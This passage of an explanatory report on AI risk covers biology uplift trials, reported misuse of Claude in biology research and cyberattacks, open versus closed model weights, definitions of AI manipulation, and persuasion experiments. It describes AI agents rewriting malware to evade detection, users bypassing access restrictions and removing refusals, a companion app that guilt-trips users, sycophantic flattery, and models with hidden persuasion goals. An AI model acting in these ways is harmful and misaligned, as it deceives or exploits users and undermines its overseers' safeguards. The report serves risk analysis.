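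A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the main result, but the wide range shows how uncertain the effect remains. If those ratios applied to the 100 hypothetical attackers who have a 1% chance each, the central estimate would add 160 deaths, and the range would run from 155 fewer deaths to 675 more.

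The results look quite different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that ranged from multiple-choice questions to coding projects, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which expert results were available.

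This study also has weaknesses. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding. Some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. Still, these problems alone can't easily explain a fourfold gain.

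Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a large difference in AI quality can't explain the contrast. A more likely explanation is that laboratory work requires more than correct answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

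### Why people read the trials differently

One reassuring interpretation of the laboratory trial is that models do well on written tests, but the difficult part of biology is hands-on work. Practical skill that people struggle to put into words is called tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced scientist can see that cells look unhealthy, while a beginner with perfect instructions may not notice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, more knowledgeable models might not help novices much.

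Yet more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier.

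This disagreement matters for predicting what newer models will do, because developers are trying to fix bad advice but not users' poor laboratory technique. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA, so a result from the summer of 2025 may not describe today's models. But a novice might not be able to follow even accurate guidance, and only another laboratory trial could show how many would succeed.

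Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model, though neither uploading images nor using the models more heavily predicted success at growing cells. People with some university training in biology might do better, since they can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. A trial of novices could therefore miss the group that benefits most.

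Some features of the laboratory trial made the work easier than a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would also have to avoid attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, but it would be equally wrong to treat every completed task as a step towards a weapon.

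When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, it added protections to stop the model from helping with certain weapons tasks. It described this as a precaution prompted by improving test results. The later trial, in which nine people finished, doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because it couldn't remove the uncertainty Anthropic was acting on.

None of this evidence covers experts who want to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses that risk under a separate threat model. This is sensible, because an expert may already have the manual skills that novices lack and need help only with the science. A model that barely helps a novice could therefore still save an expert months of work.

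### Suspected misuse in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases, outside research trials, in which users did biological research with Claude that could have helped to develop weapons. It banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards (FOX Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). Anthropic claimed that no company had previously published evidence of this kind of potential misuse (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*).

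McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users bypassed regional access restrictions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Scientists do such research to prepare for epidemics, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

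These cases prove that people evade controls to do sensitive biology with a leading model, but not that anyone meant to build a weapon. A scientist in a blocked country might hide his location because he wants a better research tool, and hide his topic because the model keeps refusing to discuss it. Of the three parts of misuse, only the capability is reasonably clear. The intent is uncertain, and so is whether Claude gave the researchers anything they could not have found elsewhere.

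A company doesn't need to prove intent before it closes an account, and waiting for proof would be foolish given the possible harm. But uncertainty about intent also makes it hard to design a rule that stops the right people. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, called for limiting such capable tools to trusted researchers. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons. His proposal would avoid guessing intent from a conversation, but it would exclude legitimate scientists who can't get approval.

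The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, a credible concern. It predicts how the first such attack might occur, so the concern is still based on trials, tests and suspicious accounts rather than an actual attack.

### Misuse in cyberattacks

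The evidence of real misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks largely without human intervention. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers of every type it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using AI this way. In most of the operations in its September report, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

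One of the operators in that report appears to work for Russian intelligence. Public reporting has linked the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

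The operator used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of the operator's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but each discovery delays attackers much less if they can replace the tools automatically.

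Criminals linked to ShinyHunters have become faster in a similar way. One affiliate collected login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliate had also broken into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

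Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale mostly affect the number of attempts in the formula. Suppose a gang has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company and AI lets it attack 400 companies a year instead of 40. It will succeed about 20 times instead of twice, even though its chance against each company hasn't changed. A test that asks only whether the model can break into a particular system would miss this. (These figures are invented too.)

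Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 16 November Google's threat intelligence team announced its first discovery of attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws without a human directing each step. The team's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, though not necessarily with entirely new methods.

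The two companies' findings are strong evidence that criminals and states use AI for serious attacks. How much harm the AI added is less certain. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, but it can't show what the same attackers would have done without Claude. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were already dangerous. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it could report only on the attackers it caught. Both companies also sell AI for defence, so they have some commercial interest in describing the threat as urgent.

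Even so, the speed of the attacks is evidence of uplift, because a person would struggle to work through 40 companies' systems in a day and a half. The attackers in the cyber cases in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos, which suggests that a company should monitor more than its most powerful system.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity describes what the model could do, such as attack well-defended systems without human help. It does not account for how many attackers will gain access to the model or how well its safeguards work. Most of the attacks Hultquist described did not require this ability. Attempted attacks are already increasing, and if malicious users gained access to a model like Astra, they could also become more likely to succeed against targets that are now too well defended.

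### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can refuse requests, monitor conversations, ban users or withdraw the model. Anthropic could investigate the Russian operation because the operators used accounts that Anthropic controlled.

The developer of an open model gives up most of these powers when it releases the weights. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. If a user does this on their own computer, the developer has no account to suspend. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't take back copies already downloaded.

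Refusals provide much less protection in an open model, because users can try to train them away. Reflection AI found that Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biological requests, the second-highest rate among the 13 open models it tested. Ten of the others refused 35.9% or less. Beam's refusals would help against a casual user who doesn't modify the model, though it still answered about a third of the requests. A determined user who removed the refusals might get an answer to every request.

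Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. Reflection AI removed some harmful content, including sexual material and sensitive personal information, but said it would add filtering designed for particular harms in future models.

Closed models have weaknesses too. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting information relevant to biological misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Attackers can steal access, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, or steal the weights. They can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The only case in Anthropic's report that involved its Fable or Mythos models was an illicit distillation attempt.

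Misuse is also easier to detect in closed models than in open ones, which distorts the evidence. Anthropic can count the misuse of Claude that it detects, but nobody can monitor an open model running on thousands of private computers in the same way. The record will therefore contain more cases from closed models even if criminals prefer open ones, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that an open model is safe.

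Reflection AI argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies and let outside researchers inspect models and find their vulnerabilities. For example, a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone else, and a university can study it without the developer's permission. Google also allows for cases where the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

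That balance probably favours openness for most present uses. Openness is harder to defend for a model that would give many people a realistic chance of causing mass deaths, because the developer could not correct a mistake. Open release also affects every later assessment that uses a moving baseline. Once people can download a model with a dangerous capability, that capability becomes part of the baseline, and the next model that has it will seem to add almost nothing.

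## What counts as manipulation

Criminals can misuse a model to manipulate people, but a model might also manipulate its users when nobody wants it to. A safety framework's definition of manipulation determines whether the framework covers the second case. Companies and lawmakers define the term differently, and philosophers haven't agreed on a definition either.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

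Suppose Ana wants her flatmate Ben to clean the kitchen. She could tell him that it's his turn and that she saw a mouse by the bin. This is rational persuasion, because she offers reasons that he can check and reject. She could tell him falsely that his mother is about to visit, which is deception. Or she could threaten to put his belongings on the street unless he cleans, which is coercion because it leaves him only one acceptable option.

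Ana could also sigh whenever Ben is in the room and mention how tired she has been, so that he feels guilty without realising that she means him to. She hasn't lied, and he is free to leave the plates in the sink, but she has still manipulated him.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In their fuller definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, since people can tell when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

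On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is a hidden way to influence someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take the same view in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and point out that manipulation doesn't require lying. For example, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can talk about real recent crashes.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "persuasion" more broadly, to mean any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. An experiment that reports how "persuasive" a model is may therefore measure good arguments and manipulative tricks together.

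### Four conditions and the cases that break them

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, covertness and the exploitation of a weakness. Many people would add harm as a fourth condition. However, each of the four is absent from at least one case that people would ordinarily call manipulation.

An example from the philosopher Kate Manne, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), challenges the view that manipulation requires conscious intent. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she feels, neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Some philosophers would deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Marcia Baron's weaker condition could include her, since it requires only that a manipulator want someone to do something and be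 reckless about how she gets them to do it. Dropping intent altogether would go too far, because a stranger who bursts into tears on a train hasn't manipulated a passenger who responds by giving up his seat.

Defining manipulation as covert influence leaves out a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why. Peer pressure and many guilt trips are just as obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually attempted manipulation that the manipulator failed to hide. That may be true of some guilt trips, but nobody tries to hide nagging, and it often works.

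Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if he meaningfully assents to it and coerced if he doesn't. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging fits neither description, because the teenager hasn't given him a good reason but he could still have refused. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more modestly treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. The cases where it misleads matter for chatbots, because a company could display a notice that its chatbot tries to keep users from leaving, then let it nag them all evening.

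The lie about Ben's mother is a problem for the third condition. If Ben believes she is coming, cleaning the kitchen is a sensible response, and believing a flatmate is hardly a weakness. Counting trust as a vulnerability would make everyone who relies on anyone else vulnerable, and the condition would then rule out almost nothing. Influence can also play on a weakness without being clearly manipulative. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through fear and may give smokers no new information, but few people would call it manipulation by the health ministry.

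Harm is the easiest condition to reject, because manipulation can leave its target better off. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so a friend makes her feel guilty until the temptation passes. Tonya is better off, and the friend probably did the right thing, but he still manipulated her. An honest way to help would have been better.

Some philosophers have concluded that no set of conditions can define manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, and a case can have more or fewer of them. Anne Barnhill suggests that, in practice, identifying what people object to in a particular influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition.

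Barnhill's approach suits AI developers, who have to decide whether to test for hidden influence, pressure or both, not whether Joan is a manipulator. A chatbot that nagged would score well on a test for hidden influence alone. A safer working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. This covers the lie, the sighing and the nagging, but does not specify how much harm they do.

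### Manipulation without a mind

Joan at least has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers an algorithm that tries out different messages and notifications and keeps whichever ones hold users' attention. It may end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers have proposed several answers:

- The algorithm manipulates people, because manipulation never required intent.
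- It doesn't manipulate anyone, because manipulation does require intent.
- It manipulates people only in a looser sense of the word.
- It manipulates people if it operates with no concern for whether its influence gives them good reasons.
- It manipulates people if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this.

Carroll and colleagues look for a kind of intent that a machine could have, starting with incentives. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. In their diagrams, a system has an incentive to influence a person when a path runs from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the system's reward.

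Consider a companion app, a chatbot that offers users friendship or romance. One evening a user says goodnight, and the app can reply in two ways. If it brings up a new topic, the user stays for 10 more minutes and comes back for 30 minutes the next day. If it says that it will be lonely, the user leaves at once but feels responsible and spends 60 minutes with it the next day. (These figures are invented.)

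| Reply | Minutes that evening | Minutes the next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| "I'll be lonely" | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The new topic works better for an app rewarded only for that evening's minutes, but loneliness works better when the app is rewarded for both days, because the user's guilt produces the extra reward. Carroll and colleagues warn that many platforms seem to be considering long-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

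An incentive to manipulate isn't enough to make a system manipulative, because the system may never learn the tactic its reward favours. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require intent. They attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates an app that sends a guilt-inducing message once by chance from an app that sends such messages systematically because they work.

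One promising test for intent is to change the consequences of a system's behavior and see whether the behavior changes. If an app switches to flattery when guilt stops bringing users back, it is behaving as if it planned its influence. Other proposals require that the system foresees the result of its action. That is harder to establish because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its weights, which researchers can't simply read directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count as manipulation.

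They also stress that this sort of intent implies nothing about whether a system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers. Their approach seems right for safety purposes, because the user feels just as guilty whether or not the app meant to cause it, and a developer can change a reward without first settling whether the system has a mind.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues divide harm into two kinds. Process harm comes from the way a model influences someone. If the model tries to get around a person's ability to reason, it has done process harm even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change and the change is bad for them.

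Suppose a chatbot tries to frighten two people into buying a useless supplement. One ignores the chatbot, and the other spends her rent money on the supplement. Both suffer process harm, but only the second suffers outcome harm. In Tonya's case, the process was harmful but the outcome was good.

Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics, both when they instruct it to and when they only give it a hidden goal. They measure outcome harm by testing whether people change their minds and act differently. Neither measure reliably predicts the other, so developers need both. Process harm is also easier to observe before release, because testers can read what a model writes but can't ethically let it seriously harm anyone.

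The claim that manipulation always does process harm depends on the idea that it damages autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. Susser and colleagues consider this damage the deepest harm of manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy need evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly notes that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices.

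Those who link manipulation to autonomy can answer that false information makes a person less able to achieve her own aims. They might also argue, as Claudia Mills does, that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", operating a person like a machine. That objection would apply even if the person's autonomy were intact. The dispute changes little for developers, since a model that regularly tries to trick people is worth fixing under either view.

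Google DeepMind doesn't always distinguish the two kinds of harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced the same research and described harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into "making harmful choices". By that description, Tonya's friend did not engage in harmful manipulation. King contrasts this with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. Neither definition covers tricking someone into a good choice or using facts to lead them to a bad one.

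### What the official texts cover

Google's exploratory threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The model must do this over the course of interactions with people, and the change must reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. A single successful trick or a slight shift in opinion would not be systematic and substantial enough to qualify. The threshold also seems to exclude propaganda that a model writes for people to read elsewhere, because those readers never interact with the model.

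OpenAI's governance framework defines the risk of manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Microsoft tracks a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". The shared wording probably comes from the European Code of Practice. Neither company explains when influence becomes distortion, or what makes distortion strategic.

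According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the European Code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. A failed attempt could therefore still break the law if it was likely to cause significant harm.

| Text | Influence it covers | Harm required | Malicious user required? |
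|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, through interaction with the model, in high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Yes, because it falls under misuse |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Strategic distortion of behaviour | Severe harm | No, but the examples all involve people running campaigns |
| Microsoft's framework | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs at scale | A threat to national security or large-scale public safety | No |
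| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal techniques or the exploitation of vulnerabilities | Significant harm, actual or likely | No |

The last column has the largest practical effect. Google's threshold describes only what a model can do and doesn't mention a user, but Google DeepMind places it among the misuse risks, which involve threat actors. The misuse rules contain no instruction to consider how often the model manipulates people unprompted, even though Akbulut and colleagues have a way to measure something close to that. The misalignment rules do cover propensities, but their threshold concerns the loss of human control. That threshold might cover an agent that manipulated its own developers, but probably not one that manipulated millions of customers.

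OpenAI's definition is broader, because it "includes" campaigns without being limited to them. Microsoft's wording would cover a model that distorted people's behaviour without being instructed to, but the company's ban on manipulative uses by customers depends on what the customer intends.

Intent also comes up in European law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the law was final, examined a ban on manipulative techniques that a system uses "purposefully". Interpreting "purposefully" to mean human purpose would have exempted every machine, so the paper adopted the same test as Carroll and colleagues, under which a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome is enough.

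Like OpenAI's single-incident floor, Article 5 can miss small harms to many people. If a model tricked millions of people into wasting a little money each, no individual would clearly have suffered significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure low-level harm in their experiments partly for this reason.

### A health campaign bot

Suppose a health ministry releases a chatbot that encourages parents to vaccinate their children against measles. In one version, the bot uses rational persuasion: it explains the risks of the disease and the vaccine and answers questions. In another, it works out which parents are most anxious and tells them true stories about children who died, without revealing that the ministry has given it a target for appointments.

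The second version is intentional and covert, and it exploits a weakness, but it does not harm the children it protects. Susser and colleagues would probably call it manipulative and then ask whether the benefit justified it, as they do with a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. The bot meets this definition, but it might not if the ministry announced the target at the start of each conversation, even if the stories stayed the same.

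None of the official texts would clearly cover the bot. Article 5 requires significant harm. Google's threshold requires severe harm, and the ministry isn't a threat actor. Microsoft's wording comes closest if the bot reaches millions of parents, but it's doubtful that leading someone to a sound decision counts as distortion.

The campaign should still interest a safety team, because the same skill would work for someone who wanted parents to refuse the vaccine. Unlike a law based only on this campaign's outcome, a capability threshold can account for that risk, because it concerns what a model could do for other users.

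### A flattering assistant

Now suppose a man shows an ordinary assistant his plan for a restaurant. The plan is poor, but the assistant calls it excellent, and he puts his savings into it. Nobody told the assistant to flatter him. Its developer had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, and people gave higher ratings to praise. (Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.)

Carroll and colleagues explain that training on human approval rewards whatever wins approval, which may include manipulation. They suggest that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because confident wording led human raters to approve incorrect answers.

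It is hard to say whether the assistant has intent. Training adapted its behaviour to what people liked. Once the developer releases it with fixed weights, it may praise every plan regardless of the consequences, even when users ask for criticism. A test that changed the consequences after release might therefore find no planning, although training had shaped the flattery just as a plan would have. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation fits this case better, because it covers any influence that disregards whether it reveals good reasons to the person, and this includes praising good and bad plans alike.

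Google's misuse rules don't cover the assistant, because no threat actor is involved. OpenAI and Microsoft might include it if thousands of people made ruinous decisions, although "strategic" doesn't describe a habit well. The man could argue under Article 5 that the assistant exploited his vulnerability and caused him significant harm, but he would have to show that wanting to hear good news is legally a vulnerability, which seems difficult.

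### A companion app

The companion app that tells users it will be lonely is a clearer case of manipulation than the flattering assistant, because it uses guilt to get something its developer wants. The tactic is only partly covert. A user may well notice that the message makes him feel guilty, but is less likely to know that the app sends it because guilt brings people back.

The developer may have asked only for longer conversations. If it never looked at how the app achieved them, it was reckless in Baron's sense. If it read the messages and kept them because they worked, it intended the manipulation and used the app as a tool.

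This difference affects which rules apply. A company that deliberately built such an app on a Microsoft service would break Microsoft's ban on manipulating users, but one that only rewarded long conversations could say it never intended to manipulate anyone. Google could treat a company that did so deliberately as a threat actor if the harm were severe, though the term seems meant for criminals and hostile states. OpenAI's examples are about politics, but its general wording could cover an app that distorted behaviour on a large enough scale.

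Article 5 fits the app better than the company frameworks do, because it doesn't require a malicious user or a disaster. Whether it applies would still depend on how serious the harm is. Losing half an hour of sleep probably isn't significant harm. Self-harm certainly is, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* lists it among the possible consequences of AI manipulation. Users who gradually stop seeing their friends fall between the two, and it would be hard to prove that the app was the reason.

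Asking users what they want, a method Carroll and colleagues describe, could help with such cases. If people say in advance that they want to spend 20 minutes a day with a companion app, and it keeps them for two hours, its developer has good reason to examine how. Some users will be glad of the extra time, so the developer should also ask them afterwards. But a company that earns more from two hours than from 20 minutes has little incentive to ask either question.

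## How far AI systems change beliefs and behaviour

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate their agreement again. Researchers compare these final ratings with those of a control group. If the chatbot group averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the chatbot's effect is 10 percentage points.

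That number counts good arguments and manipulative tricks alike, so researchers at Google DeepMind measured a model's tactics separately from its success.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Of the participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. In each country, the researchers ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health, all using Gemini 3 Pro.

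In the finance studies, participants first divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Cards:** these people had no AI. They turned over cards that argued for one fund and against the other.
- **Goal only:** these people discussed the choice with a model that had a secret goal of promoting one fund. Its instructions didn't mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.
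- **Told to manipulate:** the model had the same kind of secret goal, plus instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

After at least five exchanges, participants divided the money again. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on the plan they had chosen.

In the policy studies, people gave their views on a national issue and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, people chose between two food supplements, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, and the researchers told everyone this at the end.

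Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if someone started on the opposite side from the model and crossed the midpoint of the scale. If the person already agreed with the model, the belief counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who began at 60 on a scale ending at 100 had to reach 80.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, 35% of the opponents who read cards switched sides, or odds of about 0.54 to 1. Among those who talked to the goal-only model, 62% switched, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

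| Outcome and version of the model | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped, goal only | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Belief flipped, told to manipulate | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Belief strengthened, goal only | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Belief strengthened, told to manipulate | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
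| Petition or adviser, goal only | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Petition or adviser, told to manipulate | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Money committed, goal only | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |
| Money committed, told to manipulate | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

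The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Where an interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

The model's effect looks far larger in finance than in health partly because the finance cards it was compared with were less persuasive. Among people who already leaned the cards' way, the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17%, compared with 58% for the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group. After talking to the model that was told to manipulate, 49% of people in finance and 59% in health had a stronger belief. The model's odds ratio on this measure was therefore highest in finance, although the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was smallest there.

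Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health studies. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging.

The model changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. Of the participants who talked to the model told to manipulate, 40% signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The shares who donated to the campaign groups were 15% and 12%, a difference that could be chance. In finance, 62% staked their bonus after talking to that model, compared with 52% after reading cards. But they staked it on their own final plan, which may not have been the one the model promoted, so this partly measures how confident people felt. Neither version of the model had a clear effect on behaviour in the health studies.

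Results also varied by country, which a company that tested its model only on Americans would have missed. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

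A second AI model checked every response from the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming or maligning a group of people. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the goal-only model. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds, signed the petition or donated.

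One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, and people who encountered them were less likely to side with the model. Maligning a group, or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, was associated with more change. These are only correlations. A model might turn to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the guilt wouldn't have caused the resistance. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

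Another possibility is that ordinary argument produced most of the effect. Both versions argued one side for at least five exchanges, so the extra appeals to guilt may have added little.

The count of tactics was also rough. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones, for which people had supplied the reference answers. When experts labelled a small sample, they agreed with the judge only slightly, though more than they agreed with laypeople. Frequent miscounts can hide a real link between tactics and success.

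In the health studies, telling the model to manipulate made it more persuasive. After talking to it, 55% of opponents switched sides, compared with 41% for the model given only the goal, a significant difference. Nobody knows which tactics were responsible, because Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy studies.

### Persuading voters

Two papers on political persuasion by AI appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. David Rand was a senior author of both, so they are not fully independent.

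*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Each model received a position to argue for and one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values.

The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group. An older version of the same model managed 8.6 points. The two versions were of similar size and differed in their later training, which suggests that training can matter more than size. (Across all the models, ten times as much computing power went with about 1.6 extra points.)

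The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards on the largest models alone wouldn't keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

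Giving the chatbot a person's views, age, politics and other details so that it could tailor its arguments increased its effect by only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

The teams' results differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues saw no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but in the British experiments a chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. Those texts still moved people by about 7 points, so an AI system can persuade people without a conversation.

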